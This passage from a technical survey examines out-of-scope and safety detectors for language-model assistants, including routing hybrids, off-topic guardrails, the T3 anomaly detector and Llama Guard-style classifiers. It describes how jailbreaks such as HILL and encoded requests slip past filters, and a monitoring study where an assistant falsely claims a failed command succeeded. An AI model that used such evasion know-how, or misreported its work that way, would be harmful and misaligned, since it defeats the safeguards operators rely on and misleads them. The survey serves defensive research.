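On the five test sets that resembled SetFit's training data, F1 averaged 69.8 for SetFit, 76.0 for Claude 3 Haiku and 74.0 for the hybrid. The sixth set contained questions from a shopping forum, while SetFit had trained on queries to a shopping assistant. On this set, SetFit scored 45.9, Claude 61.9 and the hybrid 48.5. The hybrid closed only about a sixth of the gap between SetFit and Claude, compared with almost half on queries from the shopping assistant itself. Over all six sets, the hybrid's average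 delay was 55% of Claude's.

The likely reason is that SetFit made many confident mistakes on the forum questions, so those questions never reached the language model. Xu and colleagues similarly criticise hybrids for unstable routing when incoming messages drift from the training data. An operator most needs the larger model for unfamiliar messages.

Zaera, Popa and colleagues (2025) measure uncertainty from the embedding instead in *Efficient Out-of-Scope Detection in Dialogue Systems via Uncertainty-Driven LLM Routing*. They try to reconstruct each message's embedding from reference points learned in training, and treat a large error as a sign that the message is unfamiliar. Messages with high uncertainty go to a fine-tuned Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters, which reads descriptions of the classifier's three most likely intents and picks one of them or "out of scope".

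Llama's training needed no real out-of-scope messages. For each supported message, Zaera and colleagues made one example that listed the correct intent and another that listed three wrong intents, with "out of scope" as the answer. This teaches the model to reject a list that doesn't fit, whatever the message is about.

On HINT3, passing many messages to Llama gave an average F1 of 76.1, slightly better than passing on all of them (75.7). The setting that passed on the fewest messages scored 72.2. At that setting, only 70% of the out-of-scope messages to the supplement shop reached Llama, so it could not catch the other 30%. Zaera and colleagues also tested messages from their company's deployed system. Even when Llama read all of them, it caught 70% of the out-of-scope ones, and about half of its rejections were wrong.

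The small classifier can also shorten the list that the language model reads. *Intent Recognition and Out-of-Scope Detection using LLMs in Multi-party Conversations* (2025) describes a system that keeps the most likely intents until their probabilities add up to 0.85. This cut the lists by about 80% on one dataset and 50% on another. The correct intent stayed on the list for slightly more than 90% of supported messages. For the rest, the best answer available to the language model was a false "out of scope".

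### A guardrail trained on synthetic messages

A small model can also learn to read descriptions of the scope. Chua, Chan and Khoo (2024), in *A Flexible Large Language Models Guardrail Development Methodology*, trained one to compare a user's message with the system prompt, the instructions a developer gives a language model before a conversation begins. They call a message off-topic if it is irrelevant to the domain or task in the system prompt. This means the same as out of scope, except that the scope is defined by a text that can differ between applications.

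The researchers began by defining misuse and listing difficult cases, such as very short messages and messages in several languages. They then asked GPT-4o to write system prompts, each with relevant and irrelevant user messages. To vary the results, they changed the domain, length and randomness of the output, and put random words in the instructions. This produced more than two million pairs of system prompts and user messages, without involving any real users.

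Finally, they trained two kinds of classifier on a small share of the pairs. The bi-encoder turns the system prompt and the message into separate embeddings and learns to compare them. The cross-encoder reads both as a single text, so it can relate individual words in the prompt to words in the message. Both classifiers output a probability that the message is off-topic. The table compares them with other methods on 17,201 held-out pairs.

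| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-encoder, fine-tuned | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Bi-encoder, fine-tuned | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| GPT-4o mini, asked to classify the message | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| GPT-4o, told to refuse off-topic messages | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Nearest neighbours, with six examples | 0.94 | 0.63 | 0.75 |
| Cosine similarity of embeddings | 0.97 | 0.42 | 0.59 |

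Cosine similarity probably did badly because a relevant question doesn't have to resemble the instructions. For example, "Are my glasses covered?" shares few words with "You are a healthcare policy assistant". GPT-4o mini almost matched the trained classifiers without any training for the task, so the classifiers' main advantages are speed and fewer false alarms. Each classifier takes about 0.03 seconds per message on an older graphics card.

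GPT-4o wrote both the training pairs and these test pairs, which makes the test easier than real traffic. The cross-encoder also scored 0.99 on a small set written by Gemini and Claude and 0.96 on a larger one written by Llama, so it had not simply learned GPT-4o's style. But in all these sets, the off-topic messages came from asking a language model to write them, and few are likely to be as close to the scope as a question about a used-car loan sent to a bank that lends only for houses.

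Singapore's Government Technology Agency, where Chua and Khoo work, has used the off-topic guardrail internally since September 2024. The agency's applications typically reject messages that the guardrail scores above a threshold between 0.4 and 0.6.

### Why relevance would predict harm

Chua and colleagues also tested their classifiers on collections of harmful requests, pairing each request with a random system prompt from their synthetic data. The bi-encoder flagged 99% of the requests in HarmBench, 97% in TrustLLM and 86% in a set of locally relevant harmful messages. The cross-encoder flagged 83%, 78% and 74%, respectively.

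These figures are weak evidence that the classifiers detect harm. A request for bomb-making instructions is off-topic for a healthcare assistant, but so is a request for a lentil soup recipe. A good relevance detector should flag almost any request paired with a random system prompt, and these collections contain few harmless requests for testing whether the classifiers flag those too.

JailbreakBench contains both harmful and harmless requests, and the bi-encoder separated them with an AUROC of 0.92. If there were equal numbers of each, its precision and recall imply that it flagged only about 16% of the harmless ones. But the harmless requests also had random system prompts, so most of them should have been off-topic too. A perfect relevance detector would have flagged both groups and scored close to 0.5. The bi-encoder may have reacted to something else, such as the unusual wording of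 jailbreak attempts.

Checking relevance can still reduce harm in a narrow application, because most harmful requests have nothing to do with, for example, parcel deliveries. The operator does not need to list them, and loses little by turning away the request for a soup recipe. But the request to move Grandma's savings is relevant to a bank and passes the check. A message from a customer who is thinking about suicide is off-topic for a bank, and it would be terrible to reply that the assistant only handles banking. The operator therefore can't use an off-topic flag to decide which safety route a message needs.

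Like domain certification, the method needs a limited scope. Chua and colleagues point out that "off-topic" means little if the prompt is "Chat about anything". The developer of a general assistant could replace the scope with a written harm policy, but the classifier would then have to judge harm instead of relevance.

### OpenAI's check and its 0.7 threshold

OpenAI offers developers an off-topic check that needs no training. The example in its documentation page *Off Topic Prompts* describes the scope as customer support for an online shop, covering order status, returns, shipping and product questions. In this example, GPT-5 compares each message with the description, and the "confidence threshold" is 0.7.

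The sample result has a confidence of 0.85, above the threshold, but the message is not flagged. In the documentation for the JavaScript version, also called *Off Topic Prompts*, "flagged" means off-topic and the confidence score is for the assessment. So 0.85 appears to be the model's confidence that the message is on topic.

If that reading is right, the threshold affects only messages that the model has judged off-topic. A message judged off-topic with a confidence of 0.65 would pass. Lowering the threshold to zero would catch it, but would still miss every message that the model wrongly judged on-topic. Chua and colleagues' score is instead the probability that a message is off-topic, so a lower threshold can catch more of the messages that the classifier narrowly accepted.

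A threshold of 0.7 has a clear meaning only if the confidence is calibrated, so that about 70% of the judgements with a confidence of 0.7 are correct. Rafe and Das measured the average gap between confidence and accuracy for several models. For the probabilities written in Gemma-4-31B's answers, the gap was 2 percentage points on CLINC150's supported queries, 11 on business workflow decisions and 26 on a group of social-science tasks. Qwen3-14B had a gap of 20 points even on CLINC150. Good calibration on one task is therefore little reason to trust the same model's confidence on another.

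Confident mistakes can also occur mostly on out-of-scope messages. In Laskar and colleagues' tests, Jev was right 97.1% of the time when its confidence was at least 0.9. Of its 14 errors at that confidence level, 12 were on requests with no matching intent.

Calibration also depends on how common off-topic messages are. Chua and colleagues' cross-encoder was well calibrated on synthetic data, where half of the messages were off-topic. On that data, a score of 0.7 means odds of 7 to 3 that a message is off-topic. If only 1% of real messages are off-topic and the messages otherwise resemble the synthetic ones, the same score means odds of 7 to 297, or a probability of about 2.3%.

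A rejection threshold set on one task can fail badly on another. *Benchmarking candidate coverage and rejection policy transfer in typed decision models* used encyclopedia entries to set Jev's threshold for choosing "none", then applied that threshold to short texts labelled by emotion. Jev rejected 69.3% of the texts for which the right emotion was on the list. With a threshold set on the emotion texts, Jev rejected nothing on any other task.

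Setting a new threshold with 80 labelled pairs from the target task helped. Jev then rejected 82.5% of news articles whose topic was missing from the list and 3.3% of those whose topic was on it. A developer using OpenAI's check could also set a threshold using labelled messages from their own customers. They would then need examples again, though fewer than for training a classifier, and might need new ones whenever they rewrote the scope.

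## Experiments that treat unfamiliar inputs as unsafe

An off-topic check needs a written scope, which a general assistant doesn't have. Ganguly and colleagues describe acceptable use by example instead. Their detector, T3, learns from about 40,000 safe prompts and flags messages that differ from them. The researchers argue that attackers have to depart from ordinary language to get past a model's safety training.

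### How T3 scores a message

T3 turns each prompt into three embeddings, using the text encoders Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, BGE-M3 and E5-Large-v2. A difference that is faint in one embedding may be clearer in another.

For each encoder, T3 then draws balls around prompts. The ball around a safe reference prompt reaches to its k-th nearest neighbour among the other reference prompts. The ball around a test prompt reaches to its k-th nearest neighbour among the other test prompts. These balls give four features, two of which share their names with the usual measures of a detector but mean something different here:

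| Feature | Value for a test prompt |
|---|---|
| Precision | 1 if the prompt is inside at least one reference prompt's ball, otherwise 0 |
| Density | The number of reference balls that contain the prompt, divided by k times the number of reference prompts |
| Recall | The share of reference prompts inside the test prompt's own ball |
| Coverage | 1 if at least one reference prompt is inside the test prompt's own ball, otherwise 0 |

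Suppose k is 5 and there are 1,000 reference prompts and 1,000 test prompts. A request for a soup recipe is inside eight reference balls, and its own ball contains six reference prompts. Its precision and coverage are 1, its density is 8/5,000 = 0.0016 and its recall is 0.006. For safe prompts, the expected density is 0.001 and the expected recall is 0.005, so the request looks normal. An insult that is far from every reference prompt and close to other insults in the test set scores 0 on all four measures.

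Four features from each of three encoders give 12 numbers per prompt. The last step is a one-class model, trained only on the numbers from safe prompts. For this step, Ganguly and colleagues tried both a Gaussian mixture model, which describes the safe prompts as a set of overlapping bell-shaped clusters, and a one-class support vector machine (SVM), which draws a boundary around most of them.

T3 needs little data to set up and runs quickly. Its AUROC reached about 0.90 with 1,000 safe prompts. It processed a batch of eight texts in 69 milliseconds, compared with 677 for Llama Guard, Meta's safety classifier.

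### What the published error rates measure

Ganguly and colleagues define FPR@95 as the share of safe prompts that T3 flags when it catches 95% of harmful ones, but their reported values don't fit this definition. In a test with 250 safe prompts and 46 harmful ones, they report an FPR@95 of 4.35%, which matches 2 prompts out of 46 but no whole number of prompts out of 250. In another test, with 1,500 safe prompts and 600 harmful ones, almost every value matches a whole number of prompts out of 600.

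The published figure is therefore almost certainly the share of harmful prompts that the detector misses when it accepts 95% of safe ones. Random guessing would miss 95%. On this reading, the paper's reported reduction in false positives, of up to 40 times, is a reduction in missed harmful prompts, with false alarms fixed at 5% of safe prompts for every method. A 5% false alarm rate is high for a service where harm is rare. In the earlier example, with 100 harmful messages in 100,000, it would produce 4,995 false alarms.

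### Strong on toxic posts, weak on plain requests

The table gives the results of the two one-class models on some of the benchmarks, with FPR@95 as published.

| Benchmark | Harmful texts | AUROC | FPR@95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OffensEval | Offensive tweets | 0.989–0.994 | 2.0–2.5% |
| CivilComments | Toxic comments on news sites | 0.925–0.968 | 17.2–20.8% |
| PolyGuard, code | Violations of coding policies | 0.995–0.996 | 0.89–0.95% |
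| PolyGuard, HR | Violations of human resources policies | 0.997–0.998 | 0.39–0.62% |
| AdvBench | Direct harmful instructions | 0.958–0.968 | 15.8–17.3% |
| JailbreakBench | Harmful requests | 0.759–0.862 | 45.4–53.6% |
| HarmBench | Harmful requests | 0.758–0.810 | 58.5–67.0% |
| BeaverTails | Harmful requests | 0.608–0.728 | 78.5–87.6% |
| XSTest | Short harmful questions | 0.580–0.679 | 81.4–87.6% |

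On OffensEval, T3 missed 2.0% of the offensive tweets. DuoGuard, a small classifier trained on labelled harmful text, missed 75.2%, and Perspective API, a Google service that scores toxicity, missed 51.7%. Ganguly and colleagues call DuoGuard the best baseline on OffensEval, although Perspective API missed fewer tweets in the same table. Perspective API also did slightly better than T3 on CivilComments.

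The order reverses for plainly worded requests. DuoGuard had an AUROC of 0.853 on BeaverTails and 0.842 on XSTest, far above T3. Ganguly and colleagues say that subtle attacks remain difficult for all methods, but several classifiers trained on harm scored above 0.75 on these two benchmarks, and all of those beat T3. An assistant's users are more likely to send requests like these than tweets full of insults.

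Some of the comparisons are also unfair to the trained classifiers. Llama Guard normally answers "safe" or "unsafe", and Ganguly and colleagues converted its answers into a few fixed scores. This left so few possible thresholds that its FPR@95 was 100% on most benchmarks. When they instead used the probability it gave to "safe", its FPR@95 on HarmBench was 36.0%, better than T3's. The PolyGuard classifier, which shares its name with the set of policy violations, expects a prompt and a response, so they paired every prompt with the same made-up refusal.

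### Why older scores failed

Ganguly and colleagues also tested nine older ways of detecting unfamiliar inputs. On six sets of toxic text, 50 of the 54 FPR@95 values were above 90%, so in most cases these methods performed about as well as guessing.

Part of the failure comes from how the methods were adapted. Most were designed for image classifiers with many classes. No such classifier was available here, so a two-class one was trained to separate safe text from synthetic background text, and the methods that needed class scores used its output. OpenMax, for example, had only two classes' probabilities to work from, so its result is little evidence of how it would perform with a long list of intents or harms.

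The appendix therefore adds scores computed directly from text embeddings. On the toxic texts, nearest-neighbour distance had AUROCs of 0.77 to 0.84, and Mahalanobis distance had AUROCs of 0.62 to 0.73. Yet a figure in the same paper shows an AUROC of 0.944 for Mahalanobis distance in separating 10,000 safe texts from 2,000 toxic ones.

The choice of safe text may explain some of this gap. A companion figure takes its safe text only from Alpaca, a collection of instructions for assistants. If the figure with 0.944 does too, its safe texts are more alike than the benchmarks' mix of collections, and toxic text is easier to distinguish from them.

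Another possible cause is that the safe texts in the figure were the same ones used to estimate the covariance matrix. In 1,024 dimensions, a matrix estimated from 10,000 texts overfits them, so new texts look further away even if they are equally safe. If the embeddings were normally distributed, a new safe text would be further away than a fitted one in about 96% of comparisons. Overfitting alone could therefore produce an AUROC of 0.944, without any difference in toxicity. The caption doesn't mention held-out texts, so the figure is weak evidence that Mahalanobis distance makes a good safety filter.

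The distance did worse than guessing on harmful requests, with an AUROC of 0.27 on AdvBench and 0.23 on XSTest. This means a harmful request was usually closer to the centre of the safe prompts than another safe prompt was. The harmful requests in these sets are short and plainly phrased, while people ask assistants for many odd but harmless things. T3's neighbourhood features do much better on AdvBench, but they are only somewhat better than guessing on XSTest.

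T3's results depend on the encoder too. With larger encoders, of 4 and 8 billion parameters, the SVM version's FPR@95 on OffensEval rose from 2.0% to about 40%. Ganguly and colleagues conclude that T3's advantage comes from its method, not the encoder, because it still beat the older scores. But a developer who switched to one of these newer encoders would miss about 20 times as many offensive tweets.

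### Style, topic and language

The safe prompts in most of these tests come from collections of instructions and conversations with assistants, and the harmful texts come from other sources. OffensEval's harmful texts are tweets, so a detector that could only tell tweets from instructions would do very well on it. A test would need to include harmless tweets to show whether T3 detects offensive content or only the difference between tweets and instructions.

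The results on policy violations have the same problem. The safe prompts were general, so the test did not measure how T3 treats a harmless question about human resources. Some evidence indicates that topic matters. A Gaussian mixture fitted directly to embeddings had an FPR@95 above 95% on every set of toxic text but only 37% on the coding violations, which suggests that those prompts are easy to tell from everyday requests without understanding the policy.

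Ganguly and colleagues also report that T3 performs almost equally well across languages, although they describe it as trained only on English. On one set of toxic prompts in 14 languages, the AUROC of the SVM version stayed between 0.977 and 0.982. They take this as evidence that harmful text has the same geometric pattern in every language. But a detector that flagged everything not written in English would get a similar result, unless the safe test prompts also included those languages.

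A test on WildGuardMix, a collection of ordinary and adversarial prompts, directly rewards flagging unfamiliar inputs. A prompt counts as harmful if annotators labelled it harmful or if it was written in an adversarial style, so flagging a harmless prompt that imitates a jailbreak counts as a correct detection. T3's AUROC was 0.86 to 0.90.

The test on OR-Bench, which combines harmless prompts that models often refuse with toxic ones, is better controlled. T3 separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.93, but Ganguly and colleagues had fitted this version to 3,500 of OR-Bench's own harmless prompts. The result therefore shows that T3 can learn to accept borderline requests from thousands of examples, but not how often the general version would flag a harmless request such as a nurse's question about overdoses.

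### The argument over whether harm is atypical

Ganguly and colleagues answer part of this criticism with HILL, a jailbreak method that rewrites harmful instructions as a student's questions. They fitted T3 to 1,250 prompts from Dolly, another collection of instructions, then tested it on 250 more Dolly prompts and 46 HILL prompts, and the AUROC was 0.98. They suggest that T3 can separate the two sets because the HILL prompts still express harmful intent in unusual ways. Another explanation is that a single rewriting method gives its prompts a recognisable style. Testing T3 on real students' chemistry questions would help decide between these explanations.

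Neither T3 nor any other method tested did much better than guessing on hh-rlhf, a dataset of paired responses from the AI company Anthropic. In this test, the preferred responses served as safe text and the rejected ones as harmful text. The two responses in a pair may differ by only a word or phrase, and their embeddings had a cosine similarity above 0.95.

They reply that the method was not at fault, because many of the "safe" responses contained toxic text such as lists of profanities. They say T3 works when its reference set represents safe use, and that classifiers trained on harm also fail when their training data does not match the traffic. For cases near the boundary, they recommend combining T3 with a model that can reason about intent.

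The reply raises the question of whether the reference set in the main tests contained toxic text. The body of the paper names three sources of safe prompts and says none of the examples are harmful, but the appendix lists hh-rlhf as a fourth source. If the reference set included toxic text from hh-rlhf, T3 would have learned to treat some harmful language as normal, which may have contributed to the poor results on BeaverTails.

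*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) reports that the guardrail run by Sangfor, a security company, most often misses new jailbreak techniques and categories of harm that it was not trained on. Jailbreaks may look odd, but requests in a new category, such as one for help with running illegal gambling, are phrased in unremarkable ways. A detector of strange wording will miss such a request, but an embedding could still reveal it because its meaning differs from the training data.

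Even distance in meaning is useful only if harmless requests are closer to the reference set than harmful ones are. This condition is easiest to meet in a narrow service. Ganguly and colleagues found that when the safe set was mathematics and the other texts were about subjects such as cooking or philosophy, nearly all methods, including the older ones, separated them almost perfectly. An assistant that answers questions about everything has no such clear difference in subject between safe and unsafe requests, and many harmless requests will be about subjects missing from any set of 40,000 examples.

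### Scores that depend on other people's messages

Two of T3's features, recall and coverage, depend on which other messages it receives at the same time. Ganguly and colleagues say in their conference slides that they calculate the test statistics on a mixture. In a benchmark with thousands of insults, each insult has others nearby, so the ball around it is small and contains no safe reference prompts.

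A harmful message that arrives alone among ordinary ones has no such neighbours. Its ball has to extend to the k-th nearest ordinary message, and it takes in reference prompts too. If the ordinary messages come from the same distribution as the reference prompts, each reference prompt is as likely as each ordinary message to be among the closest. The expected recall with n test messages is then exactly k/n, however strange the harmful message is. Ganguly and colleagues prove the same value for safe messages, but their proof does not depend on the message at the centre being safe. Coverage fails for the same reason. Neither feature can be computed for a single message with no others to compare it with.

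They tested T3 without these two features, which comes closer to judging one live message. Its AUROC on four benchmarks was still 0.95 to 0.97, but its FPR@95 was 21% to 35%, compared with 0.1% to 1.6% for the full version. They conclude that all four features are necessary. The larger error rates are the relevant ones for a guardrail that judges messages one at a time.

Comparing messages with one another could help against someone who sends hundreds of variants of the same attack, but the decision about one person's message may then depend on what others are writing. Ganguly and colleagues built T3 into vLLM, software for running language models, where it checks partly written answers in batches of 32. The checks slowed generation by 1.5% to 6%. They did not measure how accurately T3 detected harm with such small batches.

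### Adding the model's response

The purpose of a request can be harder to detect in the prompt than in the response. If someone asks for bomb-making instructions in a code that the model understands, the response may contain them in plain words. *PROOD* (Tint, 2025) proposes a detector that examines the prompt and response together. The detector uses synthetic examples to recognise several kinds of input and gives each kind a probability, so an operator can adjust the threshold.

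Tint tested it on TrustLLM, OR-Bench and AdvBench and reports better results than earlier detectors on all three. The largest improvement in F1 was from 0.871 to 0.934. An F1 score alone doesn't show whether the detector missed less harm or raised fewer false alarms. The assistant also has to generate at least part of an answer before the detector can judge it, so a safety router would use compute on a response from the first model that it might then discard.

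Adding text to a prompt can make detection worse. Ganguly and colleagues asked a language model to write a safety analysis of each OR-Bench prompt, then placed the analysis before the prompt. This lowered the AUROC of T3's SVM version from 0.934 to 0.858. They think explicit safety labels in the analysis moved borderline harmless prompts closer to harmful ones.

In *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026) let a language model answer and record its internal activations at the last token. A sparse autoencoder, a type of neural network, breaks these activations down into thousands of simpler features, of which only about a hundred are active at once. The detector groups about 206,000 safe examples into clusters, then measures how far a new example is from the nearest cluster centre, using only the features most often active in safe data.

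On five models with at least 8 billion parameters, this detector's AUROC ranged from 0.86 to 0.94. Plain Mahalanobis distance was almost as good, at 0.84 to 0.91, so older scores can work when the representation and the safe data suit them. Chen and colleagues included the safe parts of their test benchmarks in the reference data, so style is less of a clue than in T3's tests.

The results were less impressive at a fixed threshold. With 5% false alarms, the detector caught 26% to 68% of unsafe examples, depending on the model. A simple classifier trained on labelled examples of harm caught 91% to 96%.

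### Harmless but unfamiliar text

Chen and colleagues then made the test harder by adding two kinds of harmless text absent from the reference data: descriptions of everyday situations and ordinary requests for help. The AUROC fell to between 0.27 and 0.75 across the six models tested. On three of them, the detector did worse than guessing because it rated the new harmless text as more unusual than the harmful text. Without this test, the earlier scores of up to 0.94 would have looked like evidence that the detector could identify harmful text.

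A small labelled sample corrected most of the errors. Harmful texts and unfamiliar harmless texts tended to fall into different clusters, so Chen and colleagues adjusted the scores in each cluster using 1% of each kind of text. The AUROC rose to between 0.96 and 0.99, and the false positive rate on harmless text, which had been as high as 92%, fell to at most 4.1%. But the labelled sample came from the same collections as the test data. Developers can't collect examples of a harm that nobody has thought of, so the result doesn't show that the adjusted detector would catch such a harm.

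Kadadekar (2026), in *A Safe Prototype Is Not a Safety Direction*, explains why safe examples alone may not be enough. The detector in this study is simpler than T3. It averages the embeddings of safe responses and scores a new response by its cosine similarity to that average. If μ_s and μ_u are the average embeddings of safe and unsafe responses, the average score of safe responses exceeds that of unsafe ones by

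Δ = ‖μ_s‖ − (μ_u · μ_s)/‖μ_s‖.

Suppose the safe average has a length of 0.6. If the unsafe average reaches 0.5 in the same direction, Δ is 0.1 and safe responses score higher. If it reaches 0.7, Δ is −0.1 and unsafe responses score higher. The safe examples are identical in both cases, so a developer who has only those examples cannot tell which case applies.

Kadadekar tested the detector on safe and unsafe responses to the same prompts, which held the topic fixed. On two datasets with human labels, its AUROC was between 0.46 and 0.55 across the four encoders. A classifier that used only 12 surface features, such as length and punctuation, did better. Scoring responses by their position along the line from the unsafe average to the safe average raised the AUROC to between 0.59 and 0.74, and most of that gain required at most a few hundred labelled unsafe responses.

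This study also measured how much topic can inflate a result. Detectors that read only the prompt predicted whether the response was safe with AUROCs of 0.68 to 0.83 on the full datasets. When each prompt had both safe and unsafe responses, their AUROCs fell to between 0.50 and 0.55. Kadadekar limits the conclusion to a single average and does not extend it to other one-class methods. T3 compares a prompt with many nearby examples, so it could avoid this error. However, only its hh-rlhf test holds the topic fixed, and T3 failed that test.

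### Unfamiliarity as a second opinion

Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, combine a classifier trained on safe and unsafe conversations with detectors of unfamiliar text. The aim is to flag conversations that look unsafe or unlike the training data.

The researchers trained the classifier themselves and left seven kinds of failure out of its training data, so that these would be new to it during testing. They included jailbreaks, extreme flattery and lies about failed software commands. In one example, the classifier had been trained only on successful commands, all labelled safe. When a command failed and the assistant claimed it had succeeded, the classifier classified the conversation as safe, while the other detector flagged the error message as unfamiliar.

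Feng and colleagues found that the classifier alone caught 39% of the failures on average. This rose to 45% when they added detectors based on Mahalanobis distance and on how predictable the text was. That was a larger gain than they got from a classifier with 20 times as many parameters. They set thresholds using safe conversations that resembled the training data, so the false alarm rate on unfamiliar harmless conversations could be much higher. They include 500 harmless conversations translated into Swahili to measure this, and suggest adding unfamiliar harmless conversations to the training data so that they stop being unfamiliar.

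Operators can also monitor their traffic as a whole for unfamiliar patterns. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) describes an alarm that goes off when the distribution of a safety classifier's recent scores differs from that of earlier scores. The reference prompts were harmless and most of the new ones were harmful, so the alarm could have responded to the share of harmful prompts as well as to unfamiliar wording. Either change might be worth investigating, but the alarm does not identify which messages are harmful.

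Sangfor's system groups similar conversations and sends a group to a security team once it has at least 30 members. The team decides whether the group is a new kind of harm, a harmless change in what people ask about, or noise. Confirmed harms then provide examples for training the guardrail. This avoids refusing people merely because their messages are unusual, but nobody reviews a group until it has at least 30 conversations, and a rarer harm may never reach that number.

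## Safety classifiers tested on harms outside their categories

Sangfor's security team collects examples of each new harm because its guardrail learns from labelled messages. Developers build most guardrails this way, by listing harms, gathering examples of each and training a model on them. How a guardrail handles a harm missing from the list depends on how developers trained the model and worded the categories.

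### How a guardrail uses its list

Llama Guard, which Meta released in December 2023, was one of the first guardrails built from a large language model. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) describes a prompt with four parts: a numbered list of harm categories with descriptions, an instruction to judge either the user or the assistant, the conversation, and the output format. The model first writes "safe" or "unsafe" and, if unsafe, adds a line with the codes of the violated categories. An operator can set a threshold on the probability of the first word.

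In one example, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America and the assistant suggests stealing one from a zoo. The classifier should label the question "safe" and the reply "unsafe", with the code for "Criminal Planning".

The original list had six categories. *DIESEL* (2024) gives 14 for Llama Guard 3, including defamation, intellectual property and elections.

*Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (Mo, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes RouteGuard, a newer system that divides 15 categories among five small expert models, for agent safety, cybersecurity, physical harm, non-violent misconduct and social risks. A router reads the conversation and chooses which experts should check it. It can also choose none, which the paper calls the null route. Each chosen expert outputs the violated categories in its area, or "none". The system outputs "safe" if the router takes the null route or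 every chosen expert outputs "none".

### Safe, mislabelled or miscellaneous

A guardrail may classify a harm as safe if the prompt doesn't list its category, and Llama Guard's training encourages this. Inan and colleagues took some of the unsafe training examples, deleted every violated category from the prompt and changed the label to "safe". So if the prompt doesn't list "Criminal Planning", the correct output for advice to steal a tiger is "safe".

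This lets an operator switch off categories that don't suit a service. *AILuminate* (2025), a safety benchmark from the industry group MLCommons, also lets users leave out sexual content and specialised advice, which are harmful only in some contexts. But the training doesn't distinguish between a harm that an operator left out on purpose and one that nobody thought of. RouteGuard has the same default, since its router learns to take the null route for every conversation that violates none of the 15 categories.

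A guardrail may also flag an unlisted harm under the wrong category. Inan and colleagues tested Llama Guard on OpenAI's moderation dataset, which has categories that Llama Guard's list doesn't specifically cover, such as harassment and graphic violence. The area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1.0 for a perfect detector, was 0.837 with Llama Guard's own list in the prompt and 0.847 with OpenAI's, so the choice of list made little difference. Llama Guard's scores for individual categories were lower because it often flagged a harmful message under the wrong one.

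Mo and colleagues found a much wider gap between how well guardrails detect unsafe conversations and how well they identify the category of harm. They tested guardrails on GuardZoo, which has 32,460 conversations labelled with RouteGuard's 15 categories. Without further training, the 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3 had an F1 of 69.9 for detecting unsafe conversations, but an average F1 of only 3.9 across the categories. For Qwen3Guard-8B, the figures were 80.2 and 26.6. Some of the errors probably arose because the guardrails' own categories divide the same harms differently.

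A wrong category matters a lot if the operator sends messages about self-harm to a person and refuses those about fraud, but little if the operator refuses every flagged message. Category boundaries are also hard to apply consistently. When Mo and colleagues had three commercial language models label the conversations in GuardZoo, all three agreed on both the verdict and the categories for only 62% of them, and human annotators settled the rest.

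Finally, a residual category may catch the harm. "Criminal Planning" on Llama Guard's original list covers crimes such as arson, kidnapping and theft that fit no other category, but it doesn't cover legal harms. It accounted for 3,915 of the 6,769 unsafe prompts in the dataset (58%), while suicide and self-harm accounted for 89.

### How Aegis 2.0 used its "Other" label

*AEGIS2.0* (Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues, 2025) presents a safety dataset from Nvidia whose annotators were told to choose "Other" when a conversation seemed unsafe but fit none of the 12 named categories. They then picked from a list of further hazards or described the hazard in their own words. The researchers later sorted these notes into nine new categories, including malware, fraud, manipulation and unauthorised advice. Annotators could also mark ambiguous cases "Needs Caution", leaving each operator to decide whether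 to block them.

Adding the nine categories to the classifier's prompt raised its average F1 on other datasets from 0.787 to 0.803. The score rose in three of the four tests and fell in the one on OpenAI's moderation dataset.

"Other" was therefore mainly a way for people to find harms missing from the list. The prompts came from four existing collections, so a harm absent from all four could not become a category.

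A classifier can also learn a catch-all category directly, though it may learn it less well than a named one. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (Islam and Surdeanu, 2026) describes a classifier, LEG, tested on WildGuardMix, a dataset whose test set covers 14 risk topics. LEG's F1 on prompts labelled "Others" was 79.8, its second-lowest score across the 14 topics.

### Leaving a harm out of training

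Few researchers have removed a harm from a guardrail's training data and then tested whether the guardrail still catches it. In the clearest test, Islam and Surdeanu chose four WildGuardMix topics at random, removed all the training examples on those topics and retrained LEG. LEG outputs only "safe" or "unsafe", so it only had to recognise unsafe prompts on the removed topics, without assigning them a category.

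The reported scores are F1. If each score covers only the unsafe prompts on a topic, there can be no false alarms, so precision is 1 and recall is F1/(2 − F1). The table includes recall calculated this way.

| Topic | F1, topic in training | F1, topic left out | Recall, topic in training | Recall, topic left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright violations | 87.3 | 62.2 | 77% | 45% |
| Disinformation | 98.9 | 98.9 | 98% | 98% |
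| Fraud and illegal activities | 89.9 | 88.9 | 82% | 80% |
| Violence and physical harm | 98.7 | 100.0 | 97% | 100% |

LEG would get exactly these copyright scores if it caught 24 of 31 prompts before and 14 of 31 after. The drop is large, but it may come from as few as 10 prompts.

Islam and Surdeanu conclude that LEG learns general signs of unsafe behaviour instead of memorising words linked to each topic. That fits the results for violence and fraud. But some of the removed topics were similar to ones that stayed in the training data. For example, LEG still trained on "causing material harm by disseminating misinformation", which must have helped with disinformation. No remaining topic was similar to copyright, and a request for the full text of a novel contains nothing alarming.

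Writing style may have helped too. Ghosh and colleagues say that GPT-4 generated 85% of WildGuardMix's training data. A classifier trained on it could learn how GPT-4 tends to phrase harmful requests on any topic. An unforeseen harm that people describe in their own words could be closer to the copyright case than to the other three.

Ghosh and colleagues tested their classifier on four categories absent from its training policy. Its F1 scores were 0.722 for financial advice, 0.875 for legal advice, 0.895 for medical advice, and 0.699 for sexual or otherwise unsuitable requests to image generators. Adding training data on whether a chatbot's users stay on topic raised all four scores, to between 0.748 and 0.941. However, the researchers named each new category in the prompt, so the test measured how well the classifier follows a new instruction. The categories also weren't entirely new, because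 the training taxonomy already included "Unauthorized Advice" and "Sexual".

Feng and colleagues' classifier did worse on kinds of failure it was not trained on, probably because flattery and lies about software commands look much less like ordinary harmful requests than violence or fraud does.

### New datasets, familiar harms

Cross-dataset tests are more common than tests that leave a harm out, but they can only partly substitute for them. They change the source of the messages but usually keep much the same range of harms.

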